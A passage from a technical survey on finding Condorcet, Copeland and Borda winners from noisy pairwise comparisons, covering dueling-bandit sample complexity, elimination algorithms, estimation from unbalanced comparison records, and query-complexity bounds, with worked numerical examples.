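c(n) = √( ln(K · n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) )

and δ is the error probability we accept. There are then three possible verdicts:

1. **Winner:** one option has confirmed wins over all its rivals.
2. **No winner:** every option has at least one confirmed defeat.
3. **Undecided:** the budget runs out before either of these happens.

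The chance of wrongly naming a winner or wrongly ruling one out is at most δ, even if we check after every comparison. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of falsely confirming a particular win after exactly n comparisons of that pair is at most δ/(K · n(n + 1)), which adds up to δ/K over all n. If there is a Condorcet winner, a wrong verdict requires falsely confirming its defeat by one of its K − 1 rivals. If there is none, each of the K options has at least one rival that it doesn't beat, and a wrong verdict requires falsely confirming that some option beats that rival. At most K possible false wins matter in either case, so we only have to divide δ by K, not by the number of pairs.

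*Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues, 2021) divides the error in the same way but assumes that every true margin is larger than some known h. Its test compares a pair until one option leads by a fixed number of wins, which is 28 for ten options, δ = 0.05 and h = 0.05. The table compares the two tests.

| True p(i,j) | Average comparisons for a 28-win lead | Chance that the wrong option leads | Comparisons with c(n), roughly |
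|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 47 | Almost 0 | 80 |
| 0.55 | 278 | 0.4% | 4,400 |
| 0.51 | 711 | 25% | 145,000 |
| 0.50 | 784 | Neither is right | Usually never decides |

The fixed lead needs far fewer comparisons, but it always produces a result, even for a tie. If a margin may be smaller than h, the stated error probability no longer applies. In simulations with five options, Haddenhorst and colleagues found their method fairly robust when they set h too high. But they drew the matrices at random with all margins above 0.05, so the simulations don't show what happens with near-ties. The formula for c(n) is simple, but sharper intervals would need fewer comparisons. Even then, the number of comparisons any valid test needs becomes very large as the margin approaches zero.

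*Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) reports that finding a Condorcet winner among K options takes 2K − ⌊log₂ K⌋ − 2 noise-free comparisons in the worst case, or 15 for ten options. To handle noise, Haddenhorst and colleagues follow the noise-free procedure but repeat each comparison until the result is clear. The expected total is at most of order K · ln K · ln(1/δ)/h², which is within a factor of ln K of the best possible.

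Their test can also run in the background. In one simulation with 13 options and no Condorcet winner, they started with an algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner exists and switched to a Copeland algorithm once the test ruled that out. The total loss was only a constant amount higher than if they had used the Copeland algorithm from the start.

### When we can assume that a winner exists

If we already know that a Condorcet winner exists, we can find it by eliminating every option with a confirmed defeat until one remains. This can take far fewer comparisons than confirming that the winner beats each rival. Suppose A beats B, C and D with probability 0.51 each, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B with probability 0.80 each. Confirming A's three narrow wins takes hundreds of times more comparisons than confirming the three large wins among its rivals.

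Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how much this can save. Confirming the winner's own comparisons costs about

ln(1/δ) · (sum of 1/m(i)² over all rivals i),

where m(i) is the winner's margin over i. For elimination, the algorithm has to find a large defeat for each rival. Suppose it looks for any of rival i's s(i) largest defeats, and let d(i) be the smallest margin among these. Confirming the defeats costs about

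ln(1/δ) · (sum of 1/d(i)²),

and finding them costs about

(sum of K/(s(i) · d(i)²)) + ln(1/δ) · (largest value of K/(s(i) · d(i)²)).

Looking only for each rival's largest defeat means that the defeat takes few comparisons to confirm but many to find. Saad and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs no more comparisons than the more efficient of the two approaches with the best choice of s(i). They also prove lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

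In each round, the algorithm scores each remaining option by its result against the strongest opponent found so far and by a low quantile of its margins against the other remaining options, then drops the lowest-scoring eighth. When one option is left, the algorithm checks whether the data confirm either that this option beats every rival or that every rival loses to some option. If not, the algorithm doubles the number of comparisons allowed and starts again. In simulations with 64 options, it needed fewer comparisons than an earlier method that relies on the winner's own comparisons. A 2016 method that looks for each rival's strongest opponent was sometimes competitive with 64 options, but its comparisons increased much faster as the number of options grew to 900.

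This shortcut can't replace the first step of Black's rule, because it assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, which is what that step tests. If A beat B with probability 0.49 instead of 0.51 in the example above, there would be no Condorcet winner, but B, C and D would still eliminate one another and leave A. To check that A is a Condorcet winner, we would still have to confirm that it wins its three close comparisons.

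### Pairs that are too close to call

Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that no finite number of comparisons can decide a pair whose true probability is exactly one half. Before comparing a close pair further, we can check whether its result could change the decision. If every option except i has a confirmed defeat, either i is the Condorcet winner or there is none. Black's rule will therefore choose either i or the Borda winner, and if these are the same option, the undecided pairs don't matter. For the other rules, we can try both outcomes for each undecided pair and see whether the winner changes.

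If it does, we can choose a margin ε that is too small to matter and treat any pair within ε of one half as a tie. To do this reliably, we need intervals that hold for every pair in both directions, so we replace K in c(n) with K(K − 1). Once c(n) is below ε/2, each pair is either decided or within ε of a tie. With ten options, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this takes at most about 22,000 comparisons per pair.

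We should choose ε before seeing the results, because its value can change which option wins. With ε = 0.02, all nine of design c's wins in the T-shirt example become ties. Its Copeland score falls from 9 to 4.5, while b's rises from 8 to 8.5.

Letting judges answer that neither option is better can also help. Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier (2023) study such comparisons in *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences*. The extra answer distinguishes a population split evenly between opposite preferences from one that doesn't care, although both produce p(i,j) = 1/2 if judges have to choose. Either option will do if nobody cares, but if the population is split, more comparisons won't settle the matter, and the group needs to agree on a tie-break or draw lots.

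## Estimating the scores from comparisons already collected

In practice the preference probabilities are unknown, and all we have is a record of comparisons. The simplest approach is to replace each probability with the share of comparisons that the option won. If i won w(i,j) of its n(i,j) comparisons with j, the estimates are:

p̂(i,j) = w(i,j) / n(i,j)

B̂(i) = (sum of p̂(i,j) over all rivals j) / (K − 1)

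Ĉ(i) = (number of rivals j with p̂(i,j) > 1/2) + 1/2 · (number of rivals j with p̂(i,j) = 1/2)

Statisticians call these plug-in estimates because they plug estimated probabilities into the formulas for the true scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) computes Borda scores this way from a language model's pairwise choices. It then tests whether the win rates could rise with the gap in Borda scores, as they should if a single scale of quality explained the choices.

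### Why the two estimates behave differently

If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of the Borda estimate is

√(sum of p(i,j)(1 − p(i,j))/n(i,j) over all rivals j) / (K − 1).

In the five-option matrix from the section on computing the scores, A is the Copeland winner and B is the Borda winner. With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of a single p̂(i,j) can be as large as 0.05, but the standard error of B's Borda estimate is 0.023 because the errors in its four win rates partly cancel.

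To decide whether B is really ahead of E, we need the standard error of the difference between their scores. Every win for B over E is also a loss for E, so the two estimates are not independent, and this raises the standard error of the difference from 0.033 to 0.037. The true gap is 0.0975, or 2.6 standard errors. If each person judges many pairs, that person's answers are also related, and these formulas make the estimates look more precise than they are. When everybody judges every pair, it is safer to compute the difference for each person and measure how much it varies between people.

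A Copeland estimate has no comparable margin of error. Changing one of 100 answers about A and B moves each option's Borda estimate by 0.0025. The same change usually doesn't affect the Copeland estimates, but if it turns a 51-to-49 result into a 50-to-50 one, A loses half a point and B gains half a point.

The Copeland estimate is also biased. With one comparison per pair, every p̂(i,j) is 0 or 1, so the number of rivals i beats equals the number of comparisons it wins, and Ĉ(i) equals (K − 1) · B̂(i). Both formulas therefore estimate Borda scores in this case. On average, A gets 1.80 points and B gets 2.56, although their true Copeland scores are 3 and 2. These averages approach the true scores only as the number of comparisons per pair increases. The table gives approximate values for the same matrix.

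| Comparisons per pair | A's average Ĉ (true score 3) | B's average Ĉ (true score 2) | A alone leads by Ĉ | B leads by B̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 12% | 95% |
| 101 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 22% | 99.6% |
| 1,001 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 2,501 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95% | Almost 100% |

A total of 410 comparisons is enough to identify the right Borda winner about as reliably as 25,010 identify the right Copeland winner. A is the only Copeland leader only if A wins its close comparisons with B, C and D, and E wins its close comparison with B.

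Le Caillec and colleagues measure how far the data can move before the ranking changes. For Borda, this distance is the smallest gap between any two scores, divided by √2, because the shortest way to make two scores equal is to move each halfway toward the other. For Copeland, under a strict form of strong stochastic transitivity, it is the smallest margin of any pair. The two distances are in different units, so we can't compare them directly.

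In simulations by Le Caillec and colleagues, voters' rankings varied randomly around a central ranking, and the two methods recovered that ranking almost equally well at four levels of noise. Both methods have trouble with the same pairs in this model, because options next to each other in the central ranking have both the closest majorities and the most similar Borda scores. In the five-option matrix, by contrast, A and B are almost even head to head but have very different Borda scores.

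### How much data makes counting wins reliable

Shah and Wainwright prove a guarantee for simply counting wins. Their design has n options and r trials for each pair, and each trial produces a comparison with probability p, independently of the others. We rank the options by their total number of wins and keep the top k, where k = 1 means picking a winner. Let Δ be the gap between the k-th and the (k + 1)-th highest Borda scores, averaged over all n options as Shah and Wainwright do. Their theorem has two parts:

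1. If Δ is at least 8√(log n/(npr)), counting wins finds the true top k with probability at least 1 − n^(−14).
2. If Δ can be as small as (1/7)√(log n/(npr)), every method fails with probability at least 1/7 on some preference matrix. This part assumes that n is at least 7 and p is at least log n/(2nr).

Each option takes part in about npr comparisons, so the first condition requires about 64 · log n/Δ² comparisons per option. With 100 options and a gap of 0.1, that is about 29,500 per option, or 1.5 million in total. The constant 8 is conservative. Replacing it with 4 requires a quarter as many comparisons, and the chance of error is still at most n^(−2), or 1 in 10,000 for 100 options.

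To prove the first part, take an option that belongs in the top k and one that doesn't. On average, the first wins at least nprΔ more comparisons than the second, and the variance of this difference is less than 2npr. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent variables is likely to stray from its mean, and it implies that the chance of the wrong order is at most n^(−16). There are fewer than n² such pairs of options, so the chance that any of them is in the wrong order is at most n^(−14). Hoeffding's inequality would give a weaker result when p is small, because it doesn't account for the low variance of trials that usually produce no comparison.

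For the second part, Shah and Wainwright fix k − 1 of the top k options and hide the remaining one among the other options. Each top option beats every option outside the top k by the same small margin, and all other pairs tie. When the margin is small enough, no method can reliably identify the hidden option from the data. These matrices fit the Bradley-Terry model, so even knowing that the model holds would not help in the worst case.

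Counting wins is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but the two thresholds differ by a factor of 56, which corresponds to a factor of more than 3,000 in the number of comparisons. Part of this gap arises because the first threshold applies to a far smaller chance of error than the second.

The first part of the theorem holds for any preference matrix, including one with cycles. Shah and Wainwright tested this in simulations where the task was to find the top 125 of 500 options. In all five settings that met the gap condition, counting wins found exactly the right group every time. One of these settings mixed two groups of people with opposite rankings, and another had an option that beat the top quarter but lost to everything else. Spectral MLE, a competing method designed for data that follow the Bradley-Terry model, often failed when the data did not follow it. Counting also made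 fewer errors than Spectral MLE on three tasks with known answers, such as judging which of two piano notes is higher. Crowd workers had supplied between 184 and 408 comparisons for these tasks.

### When "Copeland" means Borda

Shah and Wainwright call their method "Copeland counting", although it estimates Borda scores. Their theorem therefore does not cover finding the Copeland winner.

Other papers use different names for the same procedure. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025) uses a language model to compare features of a dataset and counts the votes for each feature. It calls this a "pairwise Borda count" and cites Shah and Wainwright for its optimality. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) describes Shah and Wainwright's method as "Borda-type".

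Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, use "Copeland" for a schedule in which every option is compared with every other. They combine this schedule with counting wins and call the result "Borda-Copeland". With one comparison per pair, the Copeland and Borda estimates are the same, so either name fits. With repeated comparisons, only "Borda" fits, because an option earns more for a 99-to-1 result than for a 51-to-49 result.

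Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 options with known quality. Comparing every pair once took 4,950 comparisons, nine times the roughly 550 used by the other methods, and produced estimates that correlated at about 0.96 with the true quality. Counting wins over about 550 random pairs did worse than fitting a Bradley-Terry model. With only about 11 comparisons per option, an option's win rate depends heavily on which opponents it was paired with, and a Bradley-Terry model adjusts for their strength.

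An adaptive tournament, which chooses each round's pairs based on earlier results, was the best method at small budgets. Repeated full rounds clearly overtook it only above 15,000 comparisons. The simulated options lie on a single scale of quality, so their true Copeland and Borda orders are the same. The study can therefore help readers choose a schedule for collecting comparisons, but not which of the two scores to use.

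### The cost for the five-option example

How many comparisons would guarantee the right answer in the five-option example with 95% confidence? By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a share based on n independent comparisons is off by m or more is at most 2e^(−2nm²). To find every true majority, each of the ten estimates must be off by less than the pair's margin. If we allow each pair a tenth of the 5% error, a pair with margin m needs

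n = ln(2 · 10/0.05) / (2m²) ≈ 3.0/m²

comparisons.

| Pairs | Margin | Comparisons per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–E | 0.02 | 7,490 | 14,980 |
| A–C | 0.03 | 3,329 | 3,329 |
| A–D, C–E | 0.05 | 1,199 | 2,398 |
| C–D, D–E | 0.10 | 300 | 600 |
| A–E, B–C, B–D | 0.30 | 34 | 102 |

The total is about 21,400 comparisons, and the two closest pairs, A–B and B–E, account for 70% of it. We need the results of both pairs to name A the Copeland winner, because B would have at least as many wins as A if B beat either A or E. We don't need the results of A–E or C–D, but skipping those two pairs would save only 334 comparisons.

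For Borda, we can use a method that Shan and colleagues describe. Pick an option, draw one of its rivals at random with equal chances, and record whether the option wins. The option's win rate estimates its Borda score directly. B leads E by 0.0975, so B comes first if every estimate is off by less than half of this. With five options sharing the 5% error, each needs

n = ln(2 · 5/0.05) / (2 · 0.04875²) ≈ 1,115

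comparisons, or about 5,600 in total. The near-ties no longer matter much. Whether B beats E 48% or 52% of the time changes B's Borda score by only 0.01.

Even 5,600 comparisons are more than necessary, because this method counts each comparison for only one of the two options. If every pair is compared equally often, each comparison counts for both. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the differences between B's score and the other options' scores then gives 145 comparisons per pair, or 1,450 in total.

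These calculations use the true margins, which nobody knows in advance. If we gave every pair as many comparisons as the closest pairs need, finding all ten majorities would take 74,900 comparisons. Adaptive methods, covered in the next section, use fewer by stopping early on pairs with a clear majority.

Borda sometimes needs more comparisons than Copeland. If ten options have a true order and the higher one in every pair wins with probability 0.60, the same calculation gives about 16,900 comparisons to find all 45 majorities. The top two Borda scores differ by 0.022, and separating them takes about 243,000 comparisons against random rivals, or 58,400 if every pair meets equally often. Shah and Wainwright note that in this kind of model the gap between neighboring scores shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of options, n, grows.

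If the gap stays the same size, however, Borda needs fewer comparisons on long lists. By Shah and Wainwright's theorem, the total number it needs then grows like K · log K, while Bengs and colleagues report that identifying the Copeland winner takes on the order of K² comparisons in the worst case.

The amount of data needed is different again if each person supplies a full ranking, since every ballot then compares every pair of options. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, study how many randomly chosen ballots are enough to predict the winner of an election. They assume that changing the winner would require changing at least a share ε of all ballots. With an error probability of δ, on the order of log(K/δ)/ε² ballots are enough for Borda, and their bound for Copeland is on the order of log³(K/δ)/ε².

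The two rules can have very different values of ε in the same election. Suppose 100 voters produce the five-option matrix exactly. If two voters who rank both A and E above B move B to the top, B ties with A and with E and becomes the Copeland winner, with 3 points to A's 2.5. Under Borda, B leads E by 39 points, and changing one ballot can reduce this lead by at most 8, so changing the winner takes at least five ballots. So ε is 0.02 for Copeland and at least 0.05 for Borda. This difference alone makes 1/ε² more than six times as large for Copeland.

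### When some pairs meet more often than others

An option's raw win rate is its wins divided by its comparisons. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) notes that this rate approximates the Borda score when pairs are drawn at random. Real records are often less balanced. For example, a website may show popular options more often, or a new option may be compared mostly with the current favorite.

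Suppose that in the five-option example, A–B and A–E meet three times as often as every other pair. The raw win rates of B and E are then

B: (3 · 0.48 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.48) / 6 = 0.587

E: (3 · 0.80 + 0.52 + 0.45 + 0.40) / 6 = 0.628.

E now comes out ahead, although the true Borda scores are 0.640 for B and 0.5425 for E. E gains from being compared often with A, which it beats easily, while A is one of B's harder opponents. Collecting more data in the same proportions won't help, because, as Gölz and colleagues show, the raw win rate converges to an average that depends on how often each pair appears. Counting total wins instead of win rates also puts E first, so Shah and Wainwright's guarantee does not apply to a record like this.

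The plug-in estimate B̂(i) avoids the problem because it calculates a win rate for each pair and then gives every rival equal weight. B's estimate again approaches 0.640, even if some pairs meet more often than others. Unequal counts make some Copeland majorities less certain than others, but Copeland estimates need no such correction because the counts don't change which side of one half a probability is on.

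Another solution is to weight each comparison by the inverse of the probability that its pair was chosen. In the example, each A–B comparison would count one third as much as a B–C comparison. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a website where users compare the answers of two language models, estimates its table of win rates this way. The method requires knowing the probabilities, and for a fixed schedule its estimates are usually noisier than the plain win rate for each pair. For an evenly matched pair that makes up a tenth of the data, the variance is nearly twice as large.

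Equal weighting has a cost too, because a pair with few comparisons counts as much as one with many. If every pair has 100 comparisons except B–E, which has five, the standard error of B's Borda estimate rises from 0.023 to 0.059. Most of the error then comes from B–E, so the best way to reduce it is to collect more comparisons of that pair. (Unequal counts also affect a fitted Bradley-Terry model, as a later section on reward models explains.)

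Even the win rate for a single pair can be misleading if it mixes different conditions in the wrong proportions, as in the earlier example of pooling two groups of raters. For example, two chatbots might be compared mostly on coding questions even though users ask just as many writing questions. Giving every rival equal weight can't correct this. We have to calculate the win rate for each kind of question and then average the rates, weighting each by how often users ask that kind of question.

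When there are too many kinds of questions to do this by hand, a machine learning model can predict the result for each question and pair. But Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that errors in these predictions carry over to the scores and make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. Their method corrects the scores using the model's errors on the comparisons people made. It assumes that every pair has some chance of being compared on every kind of question, and that, for a given question, whether people judge a pair doesn't depend on which answer they would prefer. The second assumption fails if, for example, users vote only when they strongly prefer one answer.

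### Pairs that never met

If i and j were never compared, p(i,j) could be anything from 0 to 1. The Borda scores of i and j can then each vary by 1/(K − 1), and their Copeland scores by one point. The ranges for i and j are linked, because whatever one option gains from the missing pair, the other loses.

Suppose we know every entry of the five-option matrix except the one for B and E, and let x be the probability that B beats E. B's Borda score is then 0.52 + x/4 and E's is 0.6625 − x/4, so B is the Borda winner if x is above 0.285 and E is if x is below that. For Copeland, A has three wins and B has two, or three if it beats E, so A wins alone if x is below 0.5 and ties with B if x is above 0.5. The comparisons we have might be enough to show that x is above 0.285, which settles the Borda winner, but not whether x is above 0.5, which determines the Copeland result.

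Averaging over only the rivals an option has met can be badly wrong, because it treats the missing rival as an average opponent. If A had never met E, which usually beats it, A's average over its other three rivals would be 0.533 instead of 0.45, and A would rise from fourth place to second.

A model can estimate a missing comparison, but only by adding an assumption. A and E each beat B 52% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model based on these two results would rate A and E as equal and predict that A beats E 50% of the time. In the full matrix, A beats E only 20% of the time.

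With very few comparisons, some options may have no results. Shah and Wainwright note that if p is below log n/(2nr), at least √n options on average are never compared with any other, and no method can rank them. The options can also split into groups with no comparisons between them. We can then estimate scores within each group, but we can't tell from the data whether the best option in one group is better than the worst in another.

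## Choosing which pair to compare next

If we can choose each pair after seeing the earlier results, we can stop comparing options that are clearly out of the running and concentrate on the close contenders. The aim here is to name the right winner with as few comparisons as possible. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this "pure exploration". Every comparison costs the same, even one between two poor options. (The next section covers regret, where comparing poor options costs more.)

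### Finding the Borda winner with random rivals

Comparing options with random rivals, as in the previous section, turns the search for the Borda winner into an ordinary bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Playing machine i means comparing option i with a random rival, where a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. The average payout is B(i), so any algorithm that finds the best machine also finds the Borda winner. Jamieson and colleagues call this the Borda reduction.

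Successive elimination is a standard algorithm for such problems. In each round, it compares every remaining option with a random rival and drops any option whose win rate trails the leader's by more than chance could plausibly explain. The rivals must come from the full list, including options already dropped, because otherwise the scores would change as options are eliminated.

Let g(i) be the gap between the winner's Borda score and option i's. With an error probability of δ, the search takes on the order of

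ln(1/δ) · (sum of 1/g(i)² over all options except the winner)

comparisons, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly as the gaps shrink.

In the five-option example, B wins, and 1/g² is 105 for E, 29 for C, 28 for A and 19 for D. We have to keep comparing B for as long as we compare E, which adds another 105 and brings the total to about 287. If we compared all five options as often as B and E, the total would be 526.

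Jamieson and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better without assuming something about the matrix. Their lower bound applies if there are at least four options, every p(i,j) lies between 3/8 and 5/8, and δ is at most 0.15. An algorithm that finds the Borda winner of any matrix with probability at least 1 − δ then needs, on average, at least

(1/90) · ln(1/(2δ)) · (sum of 1/g(i)²)

comparisons. This holds for every way of choosing pairs, not only for random rivals.

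The proof takes a losing option b and raises its chance of beating each rival except the winner by slightly more than g(b) · (K − 1)/(K − 2). This makes b the new winner and leaves the old winner's score unchanged. The algorithm must give different answers for the original and changed matrices, which differ only in comparisons involving b. Distinguishing two probabilities that differ by x takes on the order of 1/x² trials, so b needs on the order of ln(1/(2δ))/g(b)² comparisons. Summing this over all losing options, and halving the total because each comparison involves two options, gives the bound.

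### Active ranking and its safety margins

In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) extend elimination to sorting options by Borda score into groups of any size, such as the top ten and the rest, or into a complete ranking. In each round, their algorithm compares every unplaced option with a random rival. It places an option in a group once the option's win rate clearly falls within that group's range. They prove that the algorithm is optimal up to logarithmic factors, under conditions similar to those of Jamieson and colleagues.

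How many comparisons adaptive choice saves over a fixed schedule depends on the scores. In Shah and Wainwright's theorem for fixed data, every option needs enough comparisons to detect the gap between the kth and (k+1)th highest scores. Active ranking needs that many only for options near this border. If there are K options and neighboring scores are about 1/K apart, the total grows like K² instead of K³, ignoring logarithmic factors. But if the top k options all have the same score and the rest all share a lower one, adaptive choice saves almost nothing.

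The safety margins in the proof are very wide. To find a single winner, active ranking drops an option after t rounds if it trails the leader by more than

4 · √( ln(125K · ln(1.12t)/δ) / t ).

With δ = 0.05, the five-option example would take about 54,000 comparisons if the win rates stayed close to their true values. Heckel and colleagues used a much smaller margin in their simulations, replacing 125 with 3 and dropping the factor of 4. The same calculation then gives about 2,200 comparisons.

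Sato found active ranking overly conservative in practice. On two datasets, with budgets from 8 to 256 comparisons, it estimated Borda scores about as accurately as counting wins did. Counting was also faster because the comparisons could run in parallel. The similar accuracy is unsurprising given the wide margins. Even after 256 rounds with five options, an option would have to trail by 0.84 to be dropped, so the algorithm would still compare all five equally often. Sato also measured the average error of all the scores, not how often each method found the winner, and an adaptive search deliberately leaves the scores of weak options imprecise.

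Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that win rates from an adaptive search may be biased, because the number of comparisons depends on earlier results. For example, an option that loses its first few comparisons by chance may be dropped before more comparisons can correct its win rate, which makes the recorded rate too low on average. Reusing these win rates later therefore requires care.

### Does a Bradley-Terry model save comparisons?

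Heckel and colleagues prove that knowing the data follow a Bradley-Terry model, or a similar model with a known link function, reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor if the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. As two options get closer in quality, the margin between them and the difference between their win rates against any other option shrink in proportion, so comparing the two directly is not much more informative than comparing each with random rivals. Heckel and colleagues also show that any set of Borda scores that is possible with bounded probabilities can come from such a model, so assuming the model doesn't exclude the hard cases.

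The result does not cover comparisons that are almost certain. If the better option always wins, a sorting algorithm can find the best one using on the order of K log K comparisons. Active ranking needs on the order of K² log K, because neighboring Borda scores differ by only 1/(K − 1).

In simulations with ten options, active ranking did better than two algorithms designed for ordered options unless some probabilities were very close to 1. When Heckel and colleagues replaced some entries of a Bradley-Terry matrix with random values, those two algorithms began to fail often, while active ranking remained reliable.

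Knowing only that the options have a true order can still save many comparisons. In the earlier example where the better option wins 60% of the time in every pair, the top two Borda scores are very close, but the best option beats every rival by a margin of 0.10. An algorithm designed for ordered options can look for the Condorcet winner instead, so the number of comparisons it needs grows roughly like K rather than K². No Bradley-Terry model produces these win probabilities, because in such a model the best option would beat the worst by more than it beats the second best.

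Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, show how to get the constant factor right as well when a model of this kind does hold. They treat the choice of pairs as a game. One player divides the comparisons among the pairs, and the other looks for the option inside the top k and the option outside it that the data could most easily put in the wrong order. Their algorithm learns the best division as it goes. As δ approaches zero, its average number of comparisons matches the theoretical minimum exactly, but this guarantee doesn't cover its performance at an ordinary δ such as 0.05.

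### When a few rivals separate the leaders

Matrices with the same Borda gaps can also differ in how many rivals account for the gap between the top two options. Suppose the runner-up trails the winner by about ε/K in Borda score, for some constant ε, and all other options trail by about 1/4. The winner's lead over the runner-up may come from a single rival that the winner beats more often than the runner-up does, or it may be spread evenly over all rivals. The sum of inverse squared gaps is on the order of K² in both cases.

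Jamieson and colleagues consider the case where we know the matrix but not which option is which. If the two leaders' scores differ only because of their results against a single rival, on the order of K log K comparisons are enough. We can quickly discard the weak options as candidates and then compare the two leaders repeatedly with every rival. If the difference is spread across many rivals, we still need on the order of K² comparisons. An algorithm that has to work for every matrix can't exploit the case where one rival accounts for the difference, because the lower bound depends only on the gaps between scores.

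Their algorithm, Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity (SECS), therefore assumes that a few rivals separate the winner from each close contender:

1. Draw one rival at random from the full list and compare every remaining option with it.
2. Update each option's estimated Borda score and its estimated chance of beating that rival.
3. For every two remaining options i and j, find the k rivals against which their estimated chances differ most. Add up i's advantage over j against these rivals, plus twice i's margin over j. This total is the partial Borda gap.
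4. Drop j if i leads by more than a safety margin, either in the estimated Borda score or in the partial gap.
5. Repeat until one option remains.

Step 3 counts the direct margin twice because a win for i is also a loss for j. The user can also delay the partial-gap test until the ordinary Borda test has removed the weak options.

The guarantee holds only if, for each close contender, the differences against any k other rivals add up to at most a third of the partial gap. The main term in the bound can then fall by a factor of up to K/(k + 1)², where K is the number of options. With the recommended k = 5, this reduction can be large only if K is much greater than 36.

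On two sets of search rankers, SECS with small values of k needed as few as half the comparisons of ordinary elimination. It never picked the wrong winner, even though Jamieson and colleagues used a smaller safety margin than their proof requires. But they had removed one ranker from the larger dataset because it didn't fit the pattern and its score was very close to the winner's, which is the case where the sparsity assumption matters most.

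SECS can drop the Borda winner. In the five-option matrix, suppose E beats A with probability 0.95 instead of 0.80. B still has the highest Borda score, 0.64 to E's 0.58. But B and E now differ most against A, where E leads by 0.47. With k = 1, the partial gap favors E by 0.51, so SECS can drop B even though B does much better than E against both C and D.

### Finding the Copeland winner with random rivals

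We can also turn the search for the Copeland winner into a bandit problem. Zoghi and colleagues do this in the solver inside their Scalable Copeland Bandits algorithm. To test option i, the solver works as follows:

1. Draw a random rival j.
2. Compare i with j until it is clear which of them wins the majority, with an error probability of at most δ/K².
3. Score 1 if i has the majority and 0 otherwise.

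The average score is C(i)/(K − 1) if no pair is tied. An elimination algorithm repeats this test for the remaining options and drops those whose scores are clearly too low.

Two Copeland scores can differ by a single win, so finding the winner among K options may require comparing on the order of K² pairs. The search needs far fewer when the winner rarely loses, because only a few options can have very few losses. **At most 2d + 1 options lose to d or fewer rivals.** To see why, suppose n options do. They form n(n − 1)/2 pairs among themselves, and each pair produces one loss. Since each option has at most d losses, n(n − 1)/2 ≤ nd, so n ≤ 2d + 1.

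Now list the options from fewest losses to most. By the lemma, the option in place r has at least (r − 1)/2 losses. Suppose the winner never loses and one comparison is enough to decide each pair. An option with ℓ losses meets a rival that beats it after (K − 1)/ℓ random draws on average. Adding this up over places 2 to K gives at most

(K − 1) · (2/1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/(K − 1)),

or about 2K ln K. With 100 options, this is about 1,025 draws, compared with 4,950 pairs in the full matrix. The solver doesn't know in advance that the winner never loses, so it needs more draws to be confident, but the total grows at nearly the same rate.

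If the winner loses to L rivals, the same argument still works for options with more than 2L losses, but they need up to about four times as many draws. By the lemma with d = 2L, at most 4L + 1 options have 2L or fewer losses, and each has only K − 1 pairs to check. The total number of pairs is therefore on the order of K(L + log K). If comparisons are noisy, each pair must be compared roughly 1/m² times for a margin of m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

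Zoghi and colleagues' bound has the same form. They also allow an approximate answer, an option with at most (1 + ε) times as many losses as the winner. The bound then replaces L with 1/ε² if that is smaller. With ε = 0.1, this helps only if the winner has more than 100 losses.

The solver's main weakness is near-ties. If it draws two weak options that are almost evenly matched, it keeps comparing them even though the result can't affect which option wins. If the two are exactly tied, it might never stop, so Zoghi and colleagues assume there are no ties.

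### When Copeland needs almost every pair

If the Copeland winner loses often, finding it among K options can take on the order of K² pairs, even without noise. For example, if K is odd and the options are arranged in a circle so that each beats the next (K − 1)/2, they all have the same Copeland score. Reversing one result makes the option that now wins that pair the sole winner, so the winner depends on which pair was reversed.

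*Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* uses this circle to prove that finding all the Copeland winners can require checking every pair. Until we have checked every pair, we can't know whether all the options are tied. Gutin, Mertzios and Reidl (2018), in *Searching for Maximum Out-Degree Vertices in Tournaments*, show that finding just one winner is hardly easier. In the worst case, it takes K(K − 1)/2 checks minus at most a constant multiple of K.

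*Randomized and quantum query complexities of finding a king in a tournament* (2023) proves that randomized algorithms also need on the order of K² checks. The proof again starts from a tournament in which every option has the same score. If we reverse one result at random, an algorithm that checks K²/100 pairs finds the reversed result only about 2% of the time. Otherwise it has to guess the winner, and it is right with probability of only about 1/K.

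By contrast, finding a Condorcet winner, or confirming that there is none, takes on the order of K checks. In *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, Arora and Kumar (2026) find that even a quantum computer would need on the order of K² queries to find all the Copeland winners, though on the order of K^1.5 would be enough to find one.

A small Smith set makes the search easier. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* proves that if the set has at most s members, on the order of K · s · log K checks are enough. But the Smith set can be large even when the winner hardly ever loses. For example, if A beats every option except Z, and Z loses to every option except A, then the Smith set contains every option, although A has only one loss. Zoghi and colleagues' solver does well here because the number of comparisons it needs depends on A's losses.

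### When judges can answer "neither"

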